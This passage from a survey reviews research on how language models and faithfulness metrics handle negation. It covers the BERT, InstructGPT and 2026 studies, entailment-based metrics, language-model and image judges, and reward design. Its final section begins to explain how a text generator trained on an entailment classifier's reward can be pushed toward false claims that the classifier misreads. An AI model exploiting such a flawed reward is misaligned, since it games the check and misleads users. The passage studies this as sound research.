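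BERT memorized about 90% of the sentences it had seen but did badly on new ones. The paper gives its accuracy on the new sentences as 20% in one place and about 50% (no better than guessing) in another. The researchers then trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, and it labelled every new sentence correctly. The sentences came from an artificial language with a vocabulary of only 349 tokens, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary English. But it agrees with the MoNLI experiments, where BERT learned to reverse an inference under "not" from about a thousand labelled examples.

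The tendency to ignore negation therefore begins before entailment training. Suitable training can correct it, but SNLI and MultiNLI mostly do not provide such training.

### Model size and instruction tuning in 2023

Later language models write text one word at a time and can label a premise-hypothesis pair when given a written question about it. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested such models on both kinds of task, using models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest were GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning).

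For the completion task, the researchers used 3,360 sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller" and "drug". They measured what share of the total probability of a model's top predictions went to words on the list, so a lower share is better. The smallest model in the GPT-Neo family did best, and the share rose with size. It was 0.08 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 0.17 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT. Putting the affirmative sentence before the negated one made the smaller models much worse, because they tended to repeat the word from the affirmative sentence.

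This measure may favour small models, since a model that fills the blank with an irrelevant word gets a good score. The inference tasks do not have that problem. The table shows accuracy in percent with no worked examples in the prompt. The first column of scores gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, and the last gives InstructGPT's accuracy when the prompt included a note that the question required reasoning about negation.

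| Test pairs | Most common label | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, negation mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with added "not" | 56.5 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MultiNLI with added "not" | 39.3 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE with added "not" | 78.9 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| MoNLI | about 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

Instruction tuning helped much more than model size on the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. On RTE, both helped, and moving from GPT-J to the larger GPT-3 helped somewhat more than instruction tuning. Truong and colleagues point out that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, which may have included similar tasks. Always answering "not entailment" on RTE would also have scored about as well as InstructGPT did. On MoNLI, where "not" reverses the direction of inference, InstructGPT did worse than guessing, and mentioning negation lowered its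 score further.

InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at judging most negated pairs but worse at completing negated sentences. A model's score on a completion probe is therefore a poor predictor of how well it judges entailment. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Truong and colleagues found that ChatGPT did well in a small trial on difficult examples, and they warned that their conclusions might not hold for newer models.

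### Repeated answers in 2026

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models change their answer when a question contains a negation. For example, a model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name something else when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The paper uses 105,048 pairs of questions made from six existing benchmarks, with the negations "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The benchmarks cover general facts, reasoning about invented people and questions about images.

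They tested eight models and, for each one, counted only the questions whose original version it had answered correctly. The table gives percentages. PopQA contains questions about general facts, while SynthWorlds contains reasoning questions that come with supporting documents. The averages cover all six benchmarks for every model except Llama and OLMo, which cannot process images.

| Model | Original question correct | Answer repeated, average | Answer repeated, PopQA | Answer repeated, SynthWorlds |
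|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 67.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 43.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 44.7 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 65.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about half of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about two fifths. In the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less, the opposite of the trend on the 2023 completion task. When the models changed their answer, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases.

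GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. This probably had little effect on the repeat rates, since human annotators agreed with 98% of its judgements about repetition in a sample of Gemma's answers. A more serious concern is that people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might answer "Madrid" because it treats "not" as a mistake. The study does not distinguish this from a failure to process the word.

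The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had given it a high probability, though the strength of this link varied between models. They also repeated it more often when it was the answer that the model most often gave to negated questions of that kind. This was true in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that could be compared.

### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

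Like BERT, the models in these 2026 studies process text in layers, with a vector for each token. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens, and groups of neurons then adjust each token's vector separately. The vector of the last token determines the next word. Researchers can find which parts of this calculation affect an answer by swapping them between questions, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT.

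Yoon and colleagues used this method mainly on Gemma 3 12B, starting with negated questions that it answered suitably. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", they describe the following process:

1. In layers 8 to 11, attention heads carry information about "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of".
2. In layers 22 to 25, other heads carry it from those and other words to the last token. Very little travels there directly from "not".
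3. The last token's vector shifts in a similar direction whatever the question is about.
4. In later layers, some heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the support for "Madrid". Others take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
5. Certain neurons raise the score of a favoured city, such as "Paris".

To test the third step, the researchers subtracted the average shift from the last token's vector. Gemma then returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.5-9B, where the share rose from 1% to 12%, and almost absent in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer they chose. A single shared direction therefore explains Gemma's behaviour better than Qwen's or Llama's.

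They tested the last two steps by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question. This moved Gemma's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, while resetting randomly chosen components moved it only 2%. The selected components matter, but much of the effect must come from other components.

The neurons in the fifth step tend to promote the same few answers, whichever one the question excludes. If they promote "Paris", they help the model answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" correctly but make it more likely to get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong. This would explain why models repeat the same answers so often.

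When Gemma repeated an answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Strengthening the changes in 606 failed cases still left more than half of the failures. Removing what five heads took from these words changed 5% of the answers, doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%.

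Models are more likely to repeat an answer after negation when they were confident in it, but the cause is unknown. One possible explanation is that the model recalls the answer too strongly for the negation to overcome. Yoon and colleagues tested this by measuring how much support the selected heads gave the original answer before negation. They did not find more support in the failed cases for any of the four models they examined.

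The researchers also trained Gemma to exaggerate its own response to negation. They calculated a target for the scores of possible next words:

target = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

When β is 1, the target equals the model's scores for the negated question. Larger values amplify the change that negation makes to the scores. The method chooses β so that another word scores higher than the original answer, by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. After training on PopQA, Gemma changed its answer in 97% of PopQA cases, up from 58%, and in 85% of cases from the other benchmarks, up from 47%. Ordinary training on example answers raised these rates just as much, but taught the model to give a few stock replies. Gemma's response to "not" therefore contained enough information to find suitable alternatives, even where it had been too weak to change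 the answer.

### A shortcut in the later layers

Zhou and colleagues reached a partly different explanation using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "dog" would be right and "frog" wrong. Each prompt had an affirmative counterpart with "indeed" in place of "not". The 648 pairs came from 162 questions in four formats. They tested six models with about 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, to study what the models had learned in pre-training.

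Let g be the score for "dog" minus the score for "frog". A model gets the negated prompt right if g is above zero. The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which g is higher for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one. If "not" raises g from −5 to −1, for example, the change is in the right direction, but the model still scores "frog" higher.

Accuracy was 92% to 97% on affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% on negated ones. Sensitivity, which counts any increase in g, however small, was 95% to 98%. The models almost always responded to "not", but often too little to change the answer.

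The training history of one model, OLMo 2, suggests that accuracy near 50% can come from a bias toward the affirmative answer rather than from guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pre-training, then partly recovered. The researchers think the model learned associations such as "amphibian" with "frog" early on. They trace the bias to what they call shortcut heads, which are attention heads in the middle and later layers.

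To test this, the researchers let the last token take information only from itself and the first token, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. Gains across the six models ranged from 8 to 21 points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. Still, removing information from the later layers improved the answers, which is hard to explain unless those layers were counteracting the negation. At least 31% of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut is not the only problem.

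In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct process runs as follows:

1. Early layers carry information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from that phrase's vector whether the prompt contained "not".
2. Around layer 14, attention heads pass a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last token. For "not a gas", this representation raises the scores of words such as "solid".
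3. The same layers lower the scores of words related to the phrase itself, though less consistently.
4. Neurons in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the result into a specific answer.

Zhou and colleagues call the second step construction and the third suppression. To compare the two, the researchers listed the ten words whose scores each layer raised most and the ten it lowered most, and had a language model look for words related to the negated phrase. They found signs of construction in more than 80% of prompts and of suppression in more than 30%, and concluded that construction matters more. The comparison may favour construction, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The evidence for the last step is also weak, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components that promoted the answer in only eight.

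### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Both studies found that information about "not" reaches the last token through other words, that the models weaken the original answer while strengthening alternatives, and that they respond to negation even when they answer wrongly.

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues disagree about how the model produces the alternative answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that it mainly builds a meaning for "not Y". Yoon and colleagues argue that it weakens the original answer and promotes a common answer of the same kind, even if that is the answer the prompt rules out. The difference may come partly from the prompts. "Not a gas" has a meaning of its own, since most things that are not gases are solids or liquids. "Not the capital of Spain" describes almost everything, so a model may mostly fall back on common answers.

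Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate shortcut that overrides a sound process, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a process that is itself too weak or biased. Both explanations can be true, because a word's final score is the sum of contributions from many parts of the network. Opposing contributions can outweigh the correction for negation because they are large, because the correction is small, or both.

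Yoon and colleagues found that removing the information five attention heads took from words such as "Spain" hardly reduced repetition, which counts against the shortcut as a full explanation. But Zhou and colleagues made a much larger change by disabling nearly all attention to earlier words from a chosen layer onward. Applying that change to Yoon and colleagues' question pairs would show whether the same shortcut causes both kinds of error.

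### Finding the negation and its scope

In both sets of prompts, it is clear what "not" applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether models can find the negation cue and its scope in sentences from reviews. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten worked examples without instructions, then tested them on up to 1,078 new sentences.

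GPT-J found the negation cue in 62.0% of sentences and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%, about the same as a simple baseline (64.7%). For the scope task, the researchers marked the cue and asked for the scope in four formats. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Required output | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| the words in the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| the sentence with brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
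| the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| a 1 or 0 for each token | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Identifying the scope of a negation requires the same knowledge in every format. The large differences between formats therefore show that these models either cannot identify scope reliably or cannot always work out from ten examples what the task requires. The scores of zero probably reflect difficulty producing a long string of digits more than difficulty with negation.

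The researchers also looked for a compact internal representation of each task by recording the activity that the worked examples produced and inserting it into a run without examples. With this activity inserted, the models found the cue in 80% to 90% of the sentences they had got right with examples, but the scope in at most about half. The models seem to represent "find the negation word" more compactly than "find what it negates", although a scope is usually several words long, which alone makes it harder to output. Both models are small, so the study gives little indication of how well the leading models of 2026 identify scope.

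### Repeating an answer is not the same as accepting a false claim

Yoon and colleagues' repeat rates of 37% to 71% come from question answering, so they are not error rates for verifiers, the models that judge whether a source supports a claim. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to produce one of many acceptable answers while avoiding the one most strongly associated with the question. A verifier given "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in a source and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" in a claim only has to compare the two sentences. A model could therefore answer "Madrid" to the question and still reject the claim every time.

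BERT's results on the artificial language and InstructGPT's results in 2023 already showed that a model's ability to complete negated sentences can differ from its ability to judge them.

Judging a claim can also be harder than answering a negated question, because it may require knowing that "not" reverses the direction of entailment between broader and narrower terms. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this, so a model that passed both tests could still accept a denial broader than its source supports.

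## Negation in faithfulness scores and language-model judges

A summary may have a dozen sentences and its source several hundred, but a classifier trained on SNLI or MultiNLI is designed for one short premise and one short hypothesis. Developers of faithfulness metrics therefore score many small pairs and combine the results. A claim can then get a high score even though a later part of the source contradicts it. The classifier's errors with negation also affect the combined score, but how much is less clear, since some tests that seem to measure this have doubtful labels.

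### From sentence pairs to one score

The usual method splits the summary into sentences and the source into passages. The classifier scores each summary sentence against each passage, and the sentence keeps its highest score. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. If M(p, s) is the classifier's score for sentence s with passage p as the premise, then for K passages and m sentences:

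score(s) = max [ M(p₁, s), M(p₂, s), …, M(p_K, s) ]

score of the summary = [ score(s₁) + score(s₂) + … + score(s_m) ] / m

Taking the maximum makes sense because usually one passage supports a true claim, while most others are about something else. For long documents, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) scores each summary sentence only against the K source sentences most similar to it, each with a few neighbouring sentences for context.

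Several widely used metrics follow this pattern or part of it:

- **SummaC** applies an ordinary entailment classifier to pairs of sentences. SummaC-ZS combines the scores by a fixed rule, and SummaC-Conv learns how to combine them.
- **AlignScore** also splits the texts and combines the scores, but uses a version of RoBERTa trained on several tasks besides NLI.
- **UniEval** has the language model T5 answer yes-or-no questions about the summary.
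- **MiniCheck** is a classifier trained on synthetic examples. One version can read 32,000 tokens at once, enough for many whole documents.

The maximum can fail when, for example, a news page first reports that a bridge has reopened and later corrects the report. Suppose the summary reads "The bridge reopened on Monday. Repairs began in March." The table gives invented but plausible entailment probabilities.

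| Passage in the source | "The bridge reopened on Monday" | "Repairs began in March" |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge reopened on Monday." | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| "Repairs began in March." | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "Correction: the bridge did not reopen on Monday." | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The summary scores 0.975, although the source withdraws its first sentence. The classifier scored each pair of sentences correctly. The error comes from taking the maximum, which discards the low score from the correction. Subtracting the probability of contradiction within each pair would not help, because the first passage does not contradict the claim. The opposite claim, "The bridge did not reopen on Monday", would also score about 0.97 because of the correction, so a claim and its denial can both count as well supported.

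Longer passages can help if the correction is near the sentence it corrects and the classifier uses the extra context. Mujahid and colleagues found that AlignScore's average for summaries of legal judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each passage included two neighbouring sentences on either side, while SummaC-ZS's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. If a correction reads only "That was wrong", a classifier also needs the surrounding sentences to identify what was wrong. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced the metric FactCC, gives this kind of reason for not comparing single sentences. FactCC instead checks each summary sentence against the whole document.

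Taking the maximum also magnifies the classifier's errors, because one wrong acceptance is enough to give a false claim a high score. If a classifier wrongly accepted a false claim 2% of the time, independently for each passage, the chance of at least one acceptance among 20 passages would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real errors are not independent, and unrelated passages are easy to reject. But when a claim has an added "not", the most similar passage often asserts the opposite in nearly the same words. A classifier that ignores "not" will accept the claim because of that passage, however clearly the other passages contradict it.

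Averaging sentence scores hides a sentence whose meaning has been reversed. If nine sentences in a ten-sentence summary score 0.95 and the reversed one scores 0.05, the average is 0.86. Human judges are often stricter. In one of the datasets collected in *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for faithfulness metrics, a summary counts as consistent only if every sentence does.

### Two tests of a score

Researchers test how a metric handles negation by editing a summary and comparing the metric's scores before and after. If the edit adds a negation but keeps the meaning, as when "The bridge is open" becomes "The bridge is not closed", the score should stay the same. If the edit reverses the meaning, as in "The bridge is not open", the score should fall.

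A metric needs to pass both tests. One that gave every summary the same score would pass the first, and one that lowered the score for every "not" would pass the second whenever the flip added a negation. The table shows how the two errors described earlier, ignoring "not" and treating it as a sign of contradiction, would affect results for a source that states "The bridge is open".

| Claim | Correct judgement | If the classifier ignores "not" | If "not" signals contradiction |
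|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is not closed" | supported | rejects it | rejects it |
| "The bridge is not open" | denied | accepts it | rejects it |

Both errors lower the score of a faithful rewording, so a lower score on the first test does not show which error the classifier makes. A flip that adds "not" distinguishes them, but a classifier that makes the second error will appear to understand negation. The test therefore also needs flips that remove "not". If the source states that the bridge is not open, a classifier that marks claims down for containing "not" already gives the faithful claim a low score, and deleting the word may not lower it further.

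### Rewording with the same meaning

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran the first test on summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing or adding equivalent negations. A good metric's score should change much more after the correction than after the rewriting.

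MiniCheck and UniEval were highly sensitive to the added negations, which often lowered their scores. In one example, GPT-4 changed the summary sentence "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author "did not realize" that the test was not on that day. The two versions mean much the same, though the second is harder to read. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model prompted to rate the consistency of a summary with its source, was less sensitive. Its scores changed somewhat when GPT-4 added negations, but it still distinguished the human corrections from harmless changes.

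Mujahid and colleagues applied the same method to long documents. They used 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and 100 long answers based on computer-science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each in seven ways, including by adding "logically equivalent negations". Besides the four metrics above, they tested BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. The table gives average scores for the original texts and the versions with added negations. MiniCheck could take the full document as input, while the other metrics scored the texts against retrieved passages.

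| Metric | Legal, original | Legal, negated | Fiction, original | Fiction, negated | Science, original | Science, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
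| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores for the legal summaries fell by more than half with added negations but rose slightly with ordinary paraphrasing, to 0.85 and 0.86. AlignScore fell to 0.38 for both kinds of rewriting, so its drop may have little to do with negation. SummaC-Conv fell further for paraphrases (0.21) than for negations. SummaC-ZS also had a loss specific to negation, falling 0.16 points with added negations but remaining stable under paraphrasing.

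GPT-4o seems to have changed the meaning in many of the negated rewrites. When Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment classifier to compare them with the originals, the contradiction rate was 68% for fiction, 56% for law and 54% for science. For the other six kinds of rewriting, it was never above about 5%. The metrics that are best for ordinary rewording may therefore not be the worst at recognizing an equivalent negation.

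Mujahid and colleagues defend the rewrites by arguing that GPT-4o could spread a negation over several clauses, so that a sentence seems to contradict the original on its own but not in the context of the whole text. They add that their check cannot distinguish an intended negation from a harmful one. Entailment classifiers also tend to label sentences with negation words as contradictions even when the meaning is unchanged. The true share of reversed sentences is therefore probably lower than 54% to 68%.

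It is not zero, however. The paper prints one full example, an answer about neural networks for simulating fluids. The first sentence is soundly reworded, with "expensive" becoming "not … inexpensive". But the rewritten text also negates two of the original's claims: that data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluids, and that the choice of model depends mainly on the physical problem. Both reversals occur in the first six sentences, and a good metric should give both a lower score.

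Suppose the contradiction rates are right, and a perfect metric scores reversed sentences zero and leaves the others unchanged. By this rough calculation, MiniCheck's legal score would fall from 0.84 to 0.84 × (1 − 0.56), or 0.37, compared with a measured 0.40. UniEval's legal score would fall from 0.82 to 0.36, compared with a measured 0.39. Its science score would fall to 0.33, compared with a measured 0.32. On the fiction summaries, both metrics' scores fell less than calculated.

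The same numbers therefore fit two opposite conclusions. If the rewrites kept the meaning, MiniCheck and UniEval wrongly penalized them, and AlignScore's nearly unchanged scores on fiction were correct. But the MiniCheck and UniEval penalties were correct, and AlignScore missed the change, if the rewrites mostly reversed the meaning. Low starting scores add to the uncertainty. SummaC-Conv gave the original science and fiction texts only 0.23, and BARTScore gave them 0.03, so neither score could fall much. Until someone checks the rewritten sentences by hand, these results are weak evidence that any metric penalizes faithful negations.

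Ramprasad and Wallace's result has a milder version of the same weakness. They believed GPT-4 rarely introduced errors, but they did not check every rewrite. The ACT example is a fair test, and it shows that the problem exists for at least some faithful rewordings.

### Reversing a claim

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* reports that the summarizers of the late 2010s made more errors with names, numbers and pronouns than with negation. Collections of real summaries are therefore a poor source of polarity flips. A metric can do well on them without handling negation, so researchers have to create the flips themselves.

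*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) tested whether metrics score a faithful paraphrase above a version with the meaning flipped. A program made the flipped version by adding or removing a negation at the verb, so it shared nearly all its words with the original, while the paraphrase used different wording. For the original "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase was "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the flipped version was "Emerging economies won't remain weak". A metric that relies on word overlap will score the flipped version higher.

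COMET, a machine translation metric, scored a negated sentence higher than a faithful paraphrase in an example about how important the choice of US president is for Mexicans. The paraphrase got 1.067 and the version with "not" got 1.086. A metric based on a RoBERTa entailment classifier gave them 0.974 and 0.044. In the translation tests, Chen and Eger's entailment metrics were correct more than 90% of the time for negation, changed numbers and several other errors, while most other metrics were correct between about 10% and 80% of the time.

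These results seem to conflict with the failures of the same kinds of classifier on negated NLI pairs. The difference is partly that the task is easier. The metric compares two short sentences that should mean the same, and only has to score the flipped one lower. Most of the flips also probably added a "not", since most English sentences contain no negation. In those cases, the bias toward "contradiction" is enough to give the right answer.

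Summaries were harder. Chen and Eger's best metric, which used the entailment classifier to compare a summary directly with its source, chose correctly 72% of the time across all the kinds of error they tested. SummaC-ZS, which applied the same classifier to separate sentences, chose correctly only 53% of the time, close to guessing. These figures include spelling mistakes and scrambled word order as well as negation, and the two metrics combined the classifier's outputs differently, so the figures do not show how much splitting the text harms the detection of flips. Chen and Eger got their best results on summaries by using minus the probability of contradiction as the score. This score can detect a denial, but it is nearly as high for a claim the source never mentions as for one the source supports.

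If the classifiers were reacting to the word "not", they should do worse on reversals that leave it out. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested such reversals in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* by replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite, so that guests at a pool waited for a show to "end" instead of "commence". They changed both sentences copied from the source document and reference summaries written by people. Three of the metrics below are BERT-type models that the researchers trained on MultiNLI without its neutral pairs. The table, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows the percentage of claims each metric accepted as faithful.

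| Metric | Copied sentences, original | Copied sentences, reversed | Reference summaries, original | Reference summaries, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiNLI | 76 | 72 | 77 | 60 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 93 | 88 | 52 | 48 |
| ELECTRA, MultiNLI | 80 | 74 | 74 | 67 |
| FactCC | 73 | 65 | 41 | 37 |

In both columns, RoBERTa and FactCC barely distinguished a summary from its opposite. RoBERTa accepted 93% of the copied sentences and 88% of the reversed ones, so its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 12.4%. FactCC's accuracy fell almost as far on a set of machine-written summaries, from 86.1% to 13.0%. On the reference summaries, FactCC's accuracy rose from 41% to 63% after the reversal, but this means little because it had also rejected most of the faithful ones.

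Some replacements were unnatural, such as one that turned the White House into a "black house". But the researchers checked a sample and found that more than 90% of the labels were right, so bad examples cannot explain why RoBERTa accepted 88% of the reversed sentences. The contrast with *MENLI* is consistent with a classifier that responds more to negation words than to reversed meaning. It does not prove this, because *MENLI* compares two scores, while this test uses a fixed decision and whole documents as sources.

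*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) contains 889 pairs, each with a summary of a news article and a less faithful version in which an annotator changed one detail. It has no separate category for negation. The closest is predicate errors, which include changing "urged" to "discouraged" but also many changes that do not reverse a claim. In 116 pairs, annotators had to build a predicate error from information in the article. SummaC scored the altered version lower in 61.2% of these pairs, FactCC in 49.1%, which is about chance, and BARTScore in 96.6%.

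A metric that correctly ranks two versions of one summary may still be unable to tell whether a single summary is faithful. Ma and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen faithful summary outscored a randomly chosen altered one, where 50% is chance. For the same predicate errors, this happened 60.7% of the time with BARTScore and 53.4% with SummaC. Scores vary between articles for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, such as how closely a summary copies its source, and one altered sentence changes the average too little to stand out. No fixed threshold would therefore reliably catch the errors that BARTScore detects well in pairs.

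All twelve metrics in the study gave a lower score to the summary with "discouraged". When another annotator changed a summary to say that a footballer was considering a contract rather than that he had signed it, only eight metrics lowered their score. Individual examples prove little, but these suggest that a direct reversal of meaning is not always the hardest error to catch.

### Language models as judges

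Prompted language models can avoid some of these problems because they can read the whole source and summary together. In the bridge example, such a judge could notice that the correction withdraws the earlier sentence. GPT-4o-mini was relatively steady in the first kind of test, which is encouraging, but that test did not measure whether it would lower its score for a polarity flip.

A language-model judge may score a claim using facts learned in training instead of the source, a weakness that entailment classifiers share to a lesser degree. Ramprasad and Wallace measured this effect using claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, each paired with a document that asserts it. The faithful claim is the one the document asserts, even if that claim is false. GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported claim the higher score in 0.2% of cases when the document was true, and in 3.1% when it was false.

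The researchers changed facts by substitution rather than by adding "not", but polarity flips raise the same problem. Given the invented evidence that Aristotle never went to Athens, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may approve a summary that drops the "never", even if it understands negation perfectly. The error is uncommon for this model, at 3.1%, but that average covers well-known facts and gives little indication of how often the error occurs with fiction, satire or recently changed facts.

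### Judges that look at images

The clearest recent evidence that a judge's verdict depends on the form of a negation comes from models that judge images. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators obey prompts such as "a non-red cup". To choose a scoring method, the researchers had people label 600 generated images, then compared those labels with the answers of eight vision-language models, which answer yes-or-no questions about an image.

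For a prompt that asked for a non-wooden bench, the researchers worded one question in two ways. The affirmative form asks whether the bench is wooden, and the right answer for an image that matches the prompt is "no". The negated form asks whether it is non-wooden, and the right answer is "yes". All other questions stayed the same. The table shows agreement with the human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

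| Judge | Affirmative questions | Negated questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 | 16.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 18.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.7 | 41.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8 | 44.3 | 8.5 |
| VQAScore | 49.9 | 48.6 | 1.3 |
| mPLUG | 16.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 |

Every judge agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. Agreement fell by more than 15 points for four of the five best judges, although the images and the facts to be checked were the same. The larger Qwen3-VL lost half as much as the smaller one, but the larger InternVL3.5 lost only two points less than its smaller version.

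The losses were smaller when the researchers used each judge's probability for the correct answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict. Agreement in ranking the images fell by 4.5 to 6.9 points for five judges. For the other three, it changed by about one point or less, rising slightly for two of them. Some of the harm therefore comes from the judge's threshold between "yes" and "no". The two forms of the question also have opposite correct answers, so a general preference for one answer could explain part of the difference even if the judge interprets "non-wooden" correctly.

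For images, a simple way around the problem is to ask whether the bench is wooden and reverse the answer. This does not carry over directly to text, because a document that does not support a claim may simply not mention it.

### Leading text models

No published test appears to have had a leading language model of 2025 or 2026 score the same claim against the same source before and after a polarity flip. The closest studies use such models to grade the results of other experiments on negation. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna checked for repeated answers by deciding whether two answers, such as "Madrid" and "the city of Madrid", meant the same thing. It did not have to evaluate a negated claim against a document.

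*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) altered a small language model's internal activity to reverse the polarity of its output, and used another language model to judge whether the new text reversed the polarity and changed nothing else. The judge agreed with people on 93.7% of 1,728 examples. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most examples had the same label. Agreement was 0.61 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the judge used each label about as often as the annotators did, always giving the more common answer would have been right on roughly 91% of the examples. The paper also warns that the judge may have counted too many texts as flips.

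Recognizing a flip between two versions of one sentence is easier than finding the relevant evidence in a long source and deciding whether it supports a denial. Even so, current models probably catch most simple flips, since they scored at least 93% on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new NLI pairs without the usual giveaways. Equivalent rewordings and polarity flips would not test for denials that are broader than the source. For example, a summary might say that a company recalled none of its products when the source says only that it recalled none of its vaccines.

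## What a generator is rewarded for when the classifier misreads negation

Developers also use an entailment classifier's score as the reward when they train a text generator with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a text, the classifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The classifier's errors with negation can therefore change what the generator writes. How much they change it depends on how the classifier scores a false claim compared with the true claims the generator could make instead, and on how often the generator would have made the false claim anyway.

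### The entailment reward and its optimum

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers this way. They began with T5, a Google language model, which they had first taught to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. A second T5 model served as the entailment classifier, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The reward for a summary y is

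R(y) = (1 − a) × log E(y) + a × log [ π₀(y) / π(y) ]

Here E(y) is the classifier's probability of entailment, π(y) is the probability that the generator writes y, and π₀(y) is that probability before this training. The second term is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator. It is negative for any summary that training has made more likely. A larger a keeps the generator closer to its starting point. Roit and colleagues used a = 0.1 and a = 0.2.

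A short derivation shows which generator earns the highest average reward. Averaging R over everything the generator writes, and taking out the factor a, gives

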